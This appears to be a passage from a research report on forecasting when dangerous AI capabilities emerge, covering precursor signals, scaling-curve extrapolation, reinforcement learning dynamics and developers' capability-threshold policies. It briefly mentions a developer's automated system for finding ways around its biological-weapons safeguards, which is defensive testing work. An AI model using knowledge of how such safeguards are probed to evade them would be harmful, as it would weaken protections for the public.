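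The simple alarm failed in a second type of artificial language, where knowing the previous token helps prediction even without induction. Models formed the precursor for that reason alone, and the alarm went off in all ten runs that were blocked from acquiring induction. Howe fixed this by also requiring early signs of copying in the model's behaviour. The combined signal gave no false alarms in ten blocked runs, and in ten ordinary runs it predicted the order perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. A precursor of a dangerous capability may similarly be useful for something harmless, and a developer would discover this only by training models in which the capability can't form.

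The lead in steps also depends on the training settings, and it more than doubled when Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size. The lead was more stable as a share of training time. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84 percent of the way to induction. If a capability were due on day 60 of a large run and followed the same rule, the alarm would sound around day 51. Nine days would be enough to pause the run, but the warning would come too late to help decide whether to start it.

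Howe also found that the precursor appeared before induction in public models from three families, but these have too few comparable runs to test forecasts of timing. He recorded the predictions in his own public repository before running the experiments, which gives some protection against choosing the rule afterwards, though less than registering them with an independent body would. The greatest obstacle to using the method for dangerous capabilities is that most of them have no known precursor.

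### Extending curves of benchmark scores

The most common method is to fit a curve relating compute or loss to a benchmark score, then extend it. The first section's finding that only 39 percent of cases followed a linear trend is based on 46 tasks, of which 18 improved predictably. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. These results describe the shapes of the curves and don't measure how many forecasts were wrong, since an irregular curve can sometimes still be extended a short distance. The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. When loss was measured on one text, models trained on one corpus did better on a set of conversational questions than models with the same loss trained on another corpus. When loss was measured on a different text, Lourie and colleagues found that the models trained on the second corpus did better.

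Some of the irregularity may come from poorly chosen training settings, which affect small models more. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues found that 7.9 percent of randomly chosen settings brought a model with 4 million parameters close to its best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent for a model with 134 million. A forecaster who tries only a few settings may be extrapolating from badly trained models.

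Testing forecasts on larger, held-out models measures their failures more directly. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted curves to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 operations and forecast the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error below 3 percentage points. But the fit left out every model that scored less than 5 points above guessing, so this result doesn't apply to capabilities that don't yet show in test scores. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) repeatedly removed the models trained with the most compute and forecast the largest one from the rest. On the benchmark it tested, the forecasts were useful if the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, and unreliable otherwise.

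A forecast's accuracy also depends on its input. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) forecast scores at the end of a training run using data from the first eighteenth of the run. A measure designed around the target task predicted those scores better than loss or compute did, probably because its relation to the task changes less as training continues.

Fits across model families use public models from many developers. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues proposed calculating a few general capability scores for each model from its results on several benchmarks, then using those scores to predict its performance on harder tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that fits based on such scores predict better than those based on compute or parameter count, including for some abilities that researchers had called emergent.

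Such relations can drift as developers change their methods. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. They fitted this boundary to one period's models and checked it against the next period's. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the expected 98 percent. In mathematics, the boundary kept rising, so a given score required less and less pretraining compute. They checked only levels of compute that the earlier models had covered, so they tested for drift over time but not extrapolation to larger models.

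Some forecasts use dates and don't specify a training run. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods on 38 past models. They then used release dates to predict models' general ratings, and the ratings to predict benchmark scores. They forecast that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would solve 87 percent of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, and that agents built with less effort to draw out their abilities would solve 54 percent. Such a forecast includes the usual pace of improvement in data and methods, but a developer can't use it to predict what one planned model will do.

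### Choosing and combining methods

All of these methods forecast a capability that someone has specified in advance, so none can predict one that nobody has thought to test for. They differ in how far ahead they can forecast and in what they require before the capability appears.

| Method | Range tested | What it requires | Use if no model has shown the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PassUntil | 1.6 times the parameters | an automatic check of answers | only if models succeed occasionally |
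| Fine-tuning | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | training examples of the task | yes, if fine-tuning brings it out |
| Hints | 1,000 times the compute, in one case | worked solutions or a stronger model | yes, if someone can write the solutions |
| Rare outputs | up to 900 times the queries | a finished model and typical queries | no, unless the model already has the skill |
| Precursors | about 15 percent of a run | a known precursor and frequent checks | only if someone can identify the precursor beforehand |
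| Benchmark curves | about 100 times the compute | scores above guessing | no |

Fine-tuning and hints are the most suitable methods for forecasting a capability that no model has shown, as long as people know how to do the task. Fine-tuning doesn't forecast as far ahead, but it needs only examples of the task, while the longest forecast from hints also needed a stronger model.

The methods can also supply quantities that a frequency model lacks. PassUntil can detect a skill in models that an ordinary test would score at zero. If the forecaster also knows how often the skill occurs in the training data, each onset found this way gives a value of τ for a chosen success rate, which the forecaster can apply to a rarer skill of similar difficulty. The measurements of Jones and colleagues help the forecaster avoid recording a skill as missing during this calibration when the model has learned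 it but usually refuses to use it. For example, a model trained to refuse that gives correct instructions once in 100,000 queries has probably learned the skill.

Hints in the prompt could show which part of a capability to count in the training data. Suppose models fail at a ten-step task, even when the prompt contains the first six steps, but succeed once it also contains the seventh. The seventh step is then probably the one they can't do, so its frequency in the training data is the one to estimate. Nobody has yet used hints this way.

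A precursor is a simpler structure whose uses may be easier to count. Repeating Howe's experiment at different repetition frequencies would also show how τ varies between seeds. A more routine use of loss curves is to convert an onset measured in loss, such as the one from fine-tuning, into compute.

A frequency estimate can cover a range of compute that most of these methods can't reach. In the forecast at the end of the last section, the chance that a model has the skill rises from 15 percent at 100 billion tokens to 85 percent at 10 trillion. If parameters and tokens grow together, that is a 10,000-fold range of compute. Suppose fine-tuning a model trained on 100 billion tokens indicates that the skill won't appear within four times the compute, or about 200 billion tokens. The forecaster can lower the probability of early onset, but still knows little about when the skill will appear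 between 200 billion and 10 trillion tokens.

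## Capabilities that come from reinforcement learning and added reasoning

Most of the forecasts so far concern what a model learns by predicting text. Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The developer chooses the tasks, so a model can get a lot of practice at a skill that is rare on the web. After training, a model can also reason at length, make many attempts and use tools, any of which can produce a capability without new pretraining.

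### Learning from successful attempts

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer and give a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Such rewards are accurate, but successes may be rare, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the resulting problem to estimating rare events. In a widely used algorithm called GRPO, the model attempts each task several times, and training compares every attempt with the group:

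advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of 64 attempts succeeds, its advantage is about 7.9, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.13. If all 64 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing about that task from the rewards.

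If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in 64 independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^64

At a q of 10^-4, this is about 0.64 percent, so more than 99 percent of tasks yield no success to learn from.

A modest improvement in pretraining can change this a great deal. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. The last column of the table assumes that the model makes 768 attempts per training update and that each success raises the odds of later success by 1 percent, an invented figure.

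| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing the task | Tasks with a success in 64 attempts | Updates until half of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63.1 percent | 1 in 10,000 | 0.64 percent | 1,300 |
| 70.8 percent | 1 in 1,000 | 6.2 percent | 130 |
| 79.4 percent | 1 in 100 | 47 percent | 13 |

Each success makes further successes more likely, so learning speeds up. In the first row, the success rate stays below 1 percent for about 99 percent of the 1,300 updates and then rises quickly. In pretraining, by contrast, uses of a skill appear in the text whether or not the model has it. The calculation also ignores interference from other tasks, which could erase the effect of a rare success before the next one.

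Experiments on chess support the link with pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles, rewarding only complete solutions. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and the rank correlations between loss and score had magnitudes of 0.93 to 0.99. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. The pattern was similar in a mathematics model with 1 billion parameters. But the chess averages leave out the hardest puzzles, which the models rarely solved, so they provide little evidence about success rates near zero.

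### Partial rewards and easier tasks

Developers can help a model past the stage where every attempt fails. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles adapted from the game Manufactoria, in which a program sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the puzzles, so the model could not have read solutions written in it. Before training, the model solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress.

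The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. The partial score levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs fully correct. They then took a version of the model trained this way and rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100 percent.

Training on easier pattern-matching puzzles first also worked, leading to near-complete success on the target puzzles, which required finding a pattern in the tape. Puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary digits didn't help. On a harder set of puzzles, the rate of complete solutions stayed at zero even with partial credit.

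In theory, too, progress depends on the gap in difficulty between tasks. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives that when the next level of difficulty is far beyond what the model can already do, reward stays near zero for a long period and then jumps. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested several methods designed for tasks on which a model has no successes, and none worked on a simple graph-search task.

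Partial scores can also mislead forecasters. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model learned to write programs in Dafny, a language in which software can prove a program correct. The model received partial credit for programs that compiled but failed the proof. Its reward rose quickly, but according to the paper, this does not establish that the model got better at writing programs that pass the proof.

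### New abilities or more reliable ones?

If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, thorough testing of the pretrained model should reveal a capability in advance. Yue, Chen and colleagues argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that current methods do little more than this. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

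Suppose a model solves one problem in 30 percent of attempts and another in 1 percent. Training raises the first rate to 90 percent and lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 15.5 to 45 percent, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 96 to 50 percent.

A model can also reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved. The original model reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model on 23 of 25. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the original model's performance on these problems.

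*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two replies. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reported that longer training can enable a model to solve more problems. Wen and colleagues (2026) found that comparisons can change when researchers check the reasoning as well as the final answer.

Cheng and colleagues obtained both kinds of result. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and tested them with up to 1,024 attempts. Usually, the trained models did better than the originals with one attempt but worse with 1,024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training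 data reversed the direction of the change on one programming test.

They also compared the strategies in Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after training. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, but about 13 percent of its answers used one that was absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence that training added new strategies, because a strategy that the original model uses 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of not appearing in 16 answers. In Cheng and colleagues' mathematical model, training can increase or reduce the number of solvable problems just by changing how often a language model uses strategies it already has.

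The chess experiments showed a similar mixture. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it raised some correct moves from below 5 percent probability into the model's top three, but also strengthened wrong moves. Even 5 percent is high compared with the success rates at which learning becomes difficult.

The Manufactoria result is the best evidence here for a new ability, though it can't prove that the original model had no chance of success. If the success rate had been 1 in 10,000, there would still have been a 28 percent chance of 12,800 failures in a row. But Sun and colleagues' model made 768 attempts per training step, so at that success rate it should have found a solution about every 13 steps. Training without partial credit failed, which suggests that solutions were rarer than that.

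Cai and colleagues used a teacher's solutions to expand what models could solve. In each of three rounds, they selected 20 problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on the teacher's solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning. The five original models failed all 256 attempts at a test problem in 538 cases, and the trained models solved 226 of these. Chance may account for some of the 226, since a model can succeed on a second set of attempts without having improved. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Because the teacher supplied solutions, the gain can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

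For a forecaster, it often makes little practical difference whether a skill is new or an old one has become more reliable. Tests of the pretrained model may miss a capability that works once in a million attempts, and raising its success rate to one half would greatly increase the danger even if the underlying skill is old.

### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Once a model succeeds at some tasks, forecasters can extrapolate its progress. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour of computation on one graphics processor. They fitted the share of attempts that succeed, R, to an S-shaped curve:

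R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R_0 is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. With B = 1, the model has made 9 percent of its gain at a tenth of C_mid and 91 percent at ten times C_mid.

Researchers fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for a model with 8 billion parameters, and its extrapolation closely matched the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. But the curve's ceiling depended on the training method. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, so a curve fitted to one method could badly underestimate the results of another. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that a larger model in the same study overtook the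 smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

Khatri and colleagues tested the forecasts on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. They also excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours from the fits. Their method can therefore predict how far learning will go once it is under way, but it is little help in predicting when a model that always fails will start to succeed.

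Cheng and colleagues compared the S-curve with a simpler formula in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 training steps, and both matched those results about equally well. They then continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. In these later steps, the model trained only on mathematics followed the simpler formula more closely, while the model trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-curve predicts. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning.

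Shen and colleagues connected the simpler formula to pretraining:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g(parameters, tokens) × log10(C / C_ref)

The functions f and g come from fits to their chess models, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of compute. A forecaster can use this formula to compare ways of dividing compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning before training any of the models. In their estimates, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 percent for a 50-million-parameter model to 28 percent for a 680-million-parameter model, because the larger models were best at higher total budgets. But the formula uses the average pretraining loss and predicts an average over many puzzles, so it doesn't account for how often a single rare skill occurs in the training data.

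### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and tools

A capability can also appear when someone gives a trained model more computation. Longer reasoning lets the model replace one hard prediction with many easier ones. A model that must give the product of two large numbers immediately has to predict an answer that may not appear in its training text, but writing out the multiplication lets it use common arithmetic at each step. Longer reasoning also lets the model check its work. A model that makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps completes 100 steps correctly 37 percent of the time. If it catches and corrects half of its mistakes, that rises to 61 percent.

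Models don't always make good use of the extra room for reasoning. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning led the chess models to consider more alternatives but not to search deeper, and they still struggled with continuations of more than five moves.

Letting a model attempt a problem many times can raise its success rate without further training. In Cai and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved 3.3 percent of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition with one attempt and 46.7 percent with 256. Some of that gain could be luck, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time. The user also needs to recognize which answer is correct. This is easier for code than for laboratory protocols, so repeated attempts may help more with cyberattacks than with biology.

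Tools can supply a skill or fact that the model lacks. Sun and colleagues note that a model can solve many artificial mathematics problems by running a short Python program, and they designed their own tasks to prevent this. A search engine can supply information that a developer filtered out of the training data. The model still has to use the tool at the right time and interpret the result, but those skills may be far more common in text than the skill the tool replaces.

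### What a frequency model would have to count

The effective frequency of a skill in a text corpus describes only part of this process.

| Source of the capability | What a forecaster would have to count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | predictions in the corpus that the skill would improve |
| Reinforcement learning | tasks that require the skill, attempts at each task, and the success rate as training proceeds |
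| Longer reasoning | uses of the skills behind each step, including planning and checking |
| Repeated attempts | the number of attempts, the success rate, and how reliably someone can recognize a success |
| Tools | uses of the skills needed to operate the tool, and what the tool supplies |

For example, suppose a training run makes 768,000 attempts, and 1 percent of them, or 7,680, are at repairing weather-station logs. If the model starts with a success rate of 10^-4 on this task, it would succeed less than once on average. If it starts at 10^-2, it would succeed about 77 times on average, even without improving. The skill's frequency in the pretraining text still matters because it affects the starting success rate, but there is no general formula for calculating that rate from the frequency. An outsider making a forecast would also need to know which tasks the developer chose.

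The AlphaZero study by Neumann and Gros, described in the second section, is the closest test of the frequency theory in reinforcement learning. They also varied how randomly the trained programs chose their moves. The Zipf exponent of the board positions and the rate at which playing strength grew with model size changed together, but not in the linear relation that the quantization model predicts for language models.

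In two other games, checkers and Oware (a traditional African board game), the largest models played worse than smaller ones. Many matches converged on a small set of endings, so late positions of little strategic importance were unusually frequent. The larger models became better at judging these positions and worse at judging important early ones. A count of training experience would therefore have to account for how much each situation matters for success, as well as how often it occurs.

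AlphaZero starts without pretraining on text, so these results can't show how corpus frequency and reinforcement learning combine in a language model. None of the language-model studies here built or tested a frequency model that includes reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or tools. Huang and colleagues' method of injecting artificial tasks would allow a direct test for reinforcement learning. Researchers could add a task to pretraining at several known frequencies. Before starting reinforcement learning, they could measure each model's success rate and forecast how many updates it would need to learn the task.

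## Using these forecasts for capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has to strengthen its safeguards. Some safeguards, such as better protection against theft of a model's parameters, take months to build, so it helps to know in advance when a model will reach the threshold. GovAI credits the AI company Anthropic with publishing the first framework based on such thresholds, in September 2023 (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have drawn on them.

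### What the frameworks ask developers to forecast

Anthropic's first policy came closest to requiring the kind of forecast discussed so far. It set the testing interval in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra compute. Anthropic had to test again after every fourfold increase, or after three months of improvements to a finished model. It also had to keep a buffer, so a test should give a warning while the dangerous capability was still a sixfold increase in compute away. Because the buffer was wider than the interval, at least one test would always fall inside it. In the worst case, the warning would come when the capability was a 1.5-fold increase in compute away.

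In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged in its policy's version history that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", and that in one domain it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead (Anthropic, 2026). It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but thought quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The revised policy replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect capabilities.

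Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, has no buffer and no compute trigger. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None is specific to cyberattacks.

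One capability threshold, Anthropic's for automated research, depends directly on a forecast. The company considers it met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and automation is a plausible cause. Its policy doesn't otherwise require predicted dates for dangerous capabilities. The dates in its safety roadmap are targets for safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists a January 2027 goal for an automated system that finds ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. The company completed the system in October 2026.

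The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gave the company's Preparedness team the job of forecasting risks, with regular reports so that the company could plan ahead. It also called for new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open new routes. A 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticizes the document for giving no details of the capability tests and notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. In May 2026, when OpenAI published a separate document for California law and the EU code, it described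 the framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, set a goal of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective compute. By 2025 the company had moved to "early warning" tests, with an alert level set low enough that a model scoring below it should not reach a critical capability before the next round of tests. Setting that level requires a forecast of how much a model can improve between rounds.

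The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most explicit forecasting requirements. Developers who sign it must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. They also choose trigger points, such as amounts of training compute, for lighter tests, and set a safety margin that allows for improvement after the assessment.

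None of these documents uses skill frequency, a count of how often a skill is useful in the training data. The EU code lists reviews of training data as a source of evidence, but its example is a search for tampering.

### How much a model can learn between two tests

Suppose a developer tests a model, doubles both the parameters and the training tokens, and tests again. Compute has risen fourfold, the interval in Anthropic's first policy. If data are the limiting resource, the rule D = τ/p puts skills half as frequent as before within reach. Since p_k is proportional to k^-(α+1), the number of skills the model knows grows by a factor of

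2^(1/(α+1)) = 2^(1/1.083) ≈ 1.90

when α is 0.083. The share of the second model's skills that are new is therefore 1 − 1/1.90, or about 47 percent. The reducible loss is proportional to n^-α, so it falls by only about 5 percent.

| Compute between tests | Training data | New skills at the second test | Fall in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 27 percent | 3 percent |
| 4 times | 2 times | 47 percent | 5 percent |
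| 6 times | 2.4 times | 56 percent | 7 percent |
| 100 times | 10 times | 88 percent | 16 percent |

With α at 0.348, the share of new skills over the fourfold interval is 40 percent and loss falls by 16 percent. That share changes fairly little with α, but the fall in loss triples.

If the theory is right, a small change in loss is no reason to skip a test. The share of a model's dangerous skills that are new may not be 47 percent, though, because the new skills all come from a narrow band of frequencies. If the rarest skill the first model knew helped with one prediction in a billion, the second model adds about 18 million skills, each helping with between one in a billion and one in two billion predictions. Together they improve about 1.2 percent of predictions. Most of the new skills are probably obscure facts and turns of phrase, and the theory doesn't predict how many are dangerous.

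Whether a particular dangerous skill appears in an interval depends on whether its frequency p falls inside that band. A forecaster who knows only that p lies between 10^-10 and 10^-8, with every factor of two equally likely, should give the skill a 15 percent chance of appearing. With 20 such skills on a list, about three would appear per interval. Even one may be enough to produce a capability if the other parts are already in place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that capabilities change suddenly with scale among the limitations of its misalignment assessment.

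A sixfold buffer is hard to guarantee from frequencies. By the same arithmetic, six times the compute is only 2.4 times the data, so a forecaster would have to know p to within a factor of about 2.4. None of the ways of estimating frequency described earlier is that accurate for rare skills. Forecasts from fine-tuned small models need no frequency estimate, but they covered at most a 4.3-fold increase in compute.

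Testing by the calendar has a different weakness, in that a fixed interval becomes less protective as progress speeds up, which is when the developer most needs an early warning. To explain what it means by doubled progress, Anthropic's current policy uses the example of a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a ninefold rise in effective compute. At that pace, effective compute rises threefold in the six months between Risk Reports. At twice the pace, it rises ninefold, more than double the old fourfold limit. These figures are only an illustration in the policy, and better algorithms don't necessarily bring rarer skills within reach as more data would.

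### The cyber record of 2025 and 2026

Forecasts of AI cyber capability can be compared with what happened. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of the cyber tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In May 2026 it reported that it had revised its estimate of how long this length takes to double from 8 months to 4.7 months, and that two models had since performed above both trends.

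If task length doubles every 8 months, a tenfold increase takes about 27 months. At the revised rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, it takes about 16. A developer who had planned safeguards around the first estimate would have about 11 fewer months than expected to prepare them. Even the revised rate may be too slow for the two newest models, but two models are too few to establish another trend.

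We also can't attribute the whole revision to faster learning. A measured doubling time can shorten because testers let models work for longer, give them better tools, or change the tasks. One way to separate these effects is to retest an old model under the new conditions. Suppose the old model completed one-hour tasks under the old conditions and completes 90-minute tasks under the new ones, while a new model completes three-hour tasks. The apparent gain is threefold, but only a factor of two comes from the new model. Without this check, forecasters will tend to overestimate how much the models themselves have improved.

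OpenAI's classifications are even harder to interpret as a growth rate. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. In September it classified Astra as Critical.

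OpenAI went from High to Critical in about seven months, but its models may have improved by more or less than one level in that time. If the February model was below High, the improvement was larger than the labels suggest. The three August and September statements were about the same model, and much of the change between them was in OpenAI's evidence and how it judged that evidence. The phrase "cannot rule out" describes the evidence, and it fits either a 10 percent or a 70 percent chance that the model has the capability. The company should respond differently in those two cases.

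Nobody could have predicted the date from the trend in task length either, without first working out what task length corresponds to the Critical threshold. OpenAI's warning came from tests of a model that already existed, so it could influence the model's release but not the decision to train it.

We don't know whether counting skills would have done better, because nobody used the frequency theory to make a cyber forecast that we could check. A forecaster could have estimated how often public text requires someone to find and exploit a software flaw. But leading models also practise programming during reinforcement learning, on tasks that their developers keep private, and a count of web text would have missed that practice.

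### What a frequency estimate could be used for

The most promising use is to rank skills by when they are likely to appear. Developers can't build every test at once, so a ranking would help them decide which to build first, and it needs only relative frequencies. Suppose a typical estimate of p is off by a factor of ten in either direction, and the errors for different skills are independent. Then the ranking will put two skills whose true frequencies differ a hundredfold in the right order about 92 percent of the time. The figure is 76 percent for a tenfold difference and 58 percent for a twofold difference.

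Errors that affect both skills equally would again cancel. The ranking works best within a group of similar skills, because differences in difficulty and corpus support would still affect it. A mistaken ranking also does relatively little harm, since a developer who builds two tests in the wrong order still ends up with both.

A frequency estimate is much less suitable for setting a lower bound, meaning a scale below which a model could safely go untested. A safe bound has to use the least favourable plausible value for every input to the forecast. Take the earlier example of a skill used once in a billion predictions, with a forecast onset at a trillion tokens. Suppose the skill could be ten times more frequent than estimated, could need a tenth as many examples, and could receive nine times as much help from related text as from its own uses. The bound then falls to a billion tokens, and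 if parameters shrink in proportion to tokens, compute falls by a factor of a million. Developers passed that scale years ago, so the bound would exempt almost nothing of interest. Even this bound would fail for a small model trained specifically on the skill.

Forecasts are more useful for helping a developer choose when to test. In the invented forecast from the discussion of chance differences between runs, the probability that a model has the skill was 1 percent at 10 billion tokens, 15 percent at 100 billion and 50 percent at a trillion. If parameters grow in step with tokens, each tenfold increase in data requires a hundredfold increase in compute. Between 10 and 100 billion tokens, the skill has about a 4 percent chance of appearing during a fourfold increase in compute. Between 100 billion and a trillion, that chance is more than 10 percent. To keep it near 5 percent in the second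 range, the developer would have to test at every doubling of compute.

The wide error range is therefore a reason to test often over a wide range of scales, since no single scale stands out. This schedule is still more informative than a uniform one. It may also make sense to run quick tests on saved versions of the model during training and save thorough tests for the scales where the probability rises fastest. Reinforcement learning needs its own schedule, because the model can improve during that stage without any change in pretraining data.

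The last use is to estimate how long a data filter delays a capability. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiments, the compute slowdown reached about 30-fold for document filtering and 7,000-fold for token filtering. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, developers make up a factor of 30 in about a year and a half and a factor of 7,000 in about four years. If it grows ninefold every six months, they take about nine months and two years.

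These conversions are rough and may err in either direction. The slowdown grew with model size, so it should be greater for models larger than those in the study. But the conversions rely on loss, which may overstate how much protection filtering gives, since a user may need only one dangerous procedure out of everything the filter removed.

More importantly, the estimate applies only while nobody trains the model on the missing material. Marosi and Antal report that retraining restored the medical knowledge with less than 0.2 percent of the original number of training tokens. For a model pretrained over 60 days, that would take about three hours on the same hardware. The filtered biology models resisted retraining for longer, so three hours isn't a general figure. A filter may delay a capability for years in a model that users can reach only through a company's servers, but for much less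 time in one whose parameters anyone can download. A single estimate of the delay would hide this difference.

### Late warnings and false alarms

A developer also has to decide how likely a capability must be before it acts. If acting costs F when the capability is absent, and failing to act costs L when it is present, the developer should act once the probability exceeds

F / (F + L)

If a late warning would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the probability that the capability has appeared reaches 5 percent. In the invented forecast, that probability passes 5 percent between 10 and 100 billion tokens but doesn't reach 50 percent until a trillion. The developer would therefore strengthen its safeguards at 100 to 10,000 times less compute than the best guess for when the capability appears. This would be right on these assumptions, but in many cases the capability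 wouldn't appear until long afterward.

False alarms cause harm. Strict safeguards keep legitimate researchers from using a model, and staff who have responded to several unnecessary warnings may take the next one less seriously. Testing too often can also be harmful. When Anthropic extended its maximum interval between tests from three months to six in 2024, it said the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

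Anthropic's automated-research threshold shows how a warning can come late even with extensive measurement. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company concluded that its models had not reached the threshold. METR, an independent organization that assesses AI risks, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

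*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a November 10 filing with the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In a document dated the day before, it concluded, with stated uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are consistent because the filing is about where the company's research is heading, while the earlier document is about a single model.

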